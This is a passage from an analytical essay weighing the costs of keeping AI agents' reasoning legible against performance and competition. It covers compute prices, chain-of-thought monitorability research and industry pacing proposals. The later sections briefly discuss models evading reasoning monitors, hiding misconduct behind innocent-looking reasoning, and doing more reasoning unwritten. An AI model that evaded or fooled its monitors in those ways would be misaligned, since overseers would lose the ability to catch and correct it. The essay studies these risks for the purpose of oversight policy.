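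A company that delays loses sales and possibly its lead. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Delays matter less where the world changes slowly. AI Impacts makes this point in *Three kinds of competitiveness* about training AI systems to have human values, which it expects to take longer than other approaches but to produce systems that perform very well.

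Some agents don't compete for customers. Leike argues that a developer could accept a very large performance tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If the computation for that research would otherwise be 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. A legible procedure for such agents would be affordable even if it made them several times more expensive. The argument doesn't extend to agents that help build the next model. Amodei reports that this use of AI has sped up progress drastically since the summer of 2026, so a company that slows these agents down may fall behind its rivals. These agents' mistakes could also be among the most dangerous.

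### Cheaper computation and lost strategies

The computation that a procedure adds may soon cost very little. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter after two years.

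In the invoice example, suppose that 80 cents of the $1 added cost is computation and 20 cents is a person's time. After a 13-fold fall, the computation costs 6 cents. The threshold for L falls from $12,000 only to about $9,000, because most of the $3 was lost successes. If the success gap also widens from 4 to 10 points, the threshold more than doubles:

| Invented case, with d = 0.5 | Lost successes | Computation | Review | Pays if L exceeds |
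|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $12,000 |
| Computation 13 times cheaper | $2.00 | $0.06 | $0.20 | about $9,000 |
| Also a 10-point success gap | $5.00 | $0.06 | $0.20 | about $21,000 |

Cheaper computation also does little to reduce the competitive disadvantage of using a procedure that rivals skip. If the procedure needs 2.8 times as many tokens, it still will after prices fall, and rivals will pay the lower prices too. A company that runs millions of tasks a day will not ignore the difference, though one that runs a few hundred might.

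Bills may not be falling at all. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52% a year (0.73 log points). That is much slower than a 13-fold fall, partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers more of the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A monitor that reads the extra reasoning also has to process more tokens. One commenter on the Epoch AI article expected the full price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold, because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval.

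The success gap could widen if stronger models find more good methods that people can't follow, as AlphaGo did with move 37. Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is heading this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the content of that reasoning. Better text prediction and some architecture changes increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. A developer that insists on readable reasoning would then have to give up more performance or accept a lower d.

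In the evidence so far, including results from CaMeL, imposed structure has reduced the success of stronger models less than that of weaker ones. But benchmarks mostly contain tasks that people already know how to solve, so they are poor at detecting the loss of methods that nobody has thought of. It is reasonable to forecast that the performance loss will grow as models improve, but current tests can neither confirm nor rule this out.

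### Three positions on legibility

Most of the disagreement about legible procedures comes down to different estimates of the terms in the rule.

Some developers expect the success gap to grow, because a workflow reflects its designers' beliefs about how to do a task, which are based on what models could do at the time. On coding benchmarks, for example, fixed pipelines lost most of their early lead as models improved. Developers can also often check results directly, using tests or formal proofs. If those checks catch nearly every serious failure, a legible procedure adds little, and giving up even a few points of accuracy for it is a waste. I find this argument convincing for work with reliable checks that nobody can game, but much weaker when an agent can copy the reference solution from GitHub or when a mistake surfaces only months later.

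Developers may also gain performance by letting a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra. Many users probably never read the reasoning anyway.

People who would accept lower performance to keep oversight give more weight to h and L. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods. Because monitorability may be fragile, they also ask developers to consider how each design decision affects it. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) adds that OpenAI has admitted better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

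The rule also leaves out another argument for this side. Records are one of the main ways to find out how often agents misbehave, so a developer that gives them up because h seems low also gives up evidence that could show the estimate was wrong. And if a generation of models and tools comes to depend on unreadable reasoning, going back could be expensive. While h is so uncertain, it makes sense to accept some extra loss of performance to keep the option of readable reasoning open.

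How much more performance is worth giving up for readable reasoning depends on whether developers can restore readability later. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to evade one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. This makes the loss of readability look less permanent, but these models still reasoned in text, so the result may not carry over to a model that does most of its reasoning between tokens.

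Critics of legible records focus on d. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that a monitor can fail when an agent's written reasoning is the main clue to its misconduct. A tidy record may also make people less careful. Suppose a company used to stop 20% of bad payments through random checks. It introduces readable records, drops the checks because the records look thorough, and then stops only 10%. The added share is −0.1, so the company is paying for a procedure that increases its losses.

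Companies using a procedure can measure d, but not h or L. They could plant failures in an agent's work and count how many of those failures people stop in time, with and without the record. Planting a hundred failures under each condition would estimate the difference to within about 0.14, which is enough to tell 0.5 from 0.1. The estimate would probably be too high, because planted failures may be easier to find than ones an agent conceals. But if the record doesn't clearly help with planted failures, a company has little reason to trust it with real ones.

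### Would pacing ease the pressure?

Competition adds another cost to the rule. Suppose the invoice agent's maker also loses $2 of profit per task because customers move to a rival that doesn't use the procedure. The threshold for L then rises from $12,000 to $20,000. If every rival had to meet the same standard, the $2 loss would disappear, leaving only the original $3 cost.

A single company can't bring this about by holding back. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was about how customers may use a model, but a company that accepts a performance loss for the sake of oversight faces the same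 problem. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company will hold back further scaling if necessary but can't solve the problem alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is more optimistic about voluntary action. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then tend to become more interested in those practices. Readable reasoning could spread this way if enough researchers cared about it, although customers who want faster answers would still push companies away from it.

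The proposals of autumn 2026 would reduce some burdens more than others. Amodei wants a law that stops companies from using a much stronger model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. This would reduce the time-to-deployment tax on internal research agents, because a company could spend those weeks checking whether it can still monitor the model without falling behind rivals. It would not reduce a performance tax on products, because a company could still sell a less readable model that gives better or cheaper answers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

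Amodei also proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, so they might find mistakes such as an accidental penalty on written reasoning.

OpenAI's proposal bears more directly on legibility. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If someone enforced it, every leading company would have to accept the performance loss that comes with monitorability, and none would lose customers by doing so. But as Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen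 to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. A limit on how low perplexity can go would therefore offer some indirect protection for readable reasoning. But changes in architecture can also let models do more without written reasoning, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a model that is much harder to monitor. The rules would also need a direct test of monitorability.

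A private agreement to keep reasoning readable might also be illegal. According to a Lawfare article on joint pauses in AI development, a company that pauses alone runs little risk under US antitrust law, because the law targets agreements between competitors. The risk grows as companies make firmer commitments to each other. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company currently winning the AI race.

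All these proposals target companies that build frontier models. An insurer choosing between an unconstrained agent and a fixed workflow would still be competing with other insurers. Its best reason to choose the workflow may be commercial, if readable records save its reviewers more time than they lose to the workflow's lower success rate.
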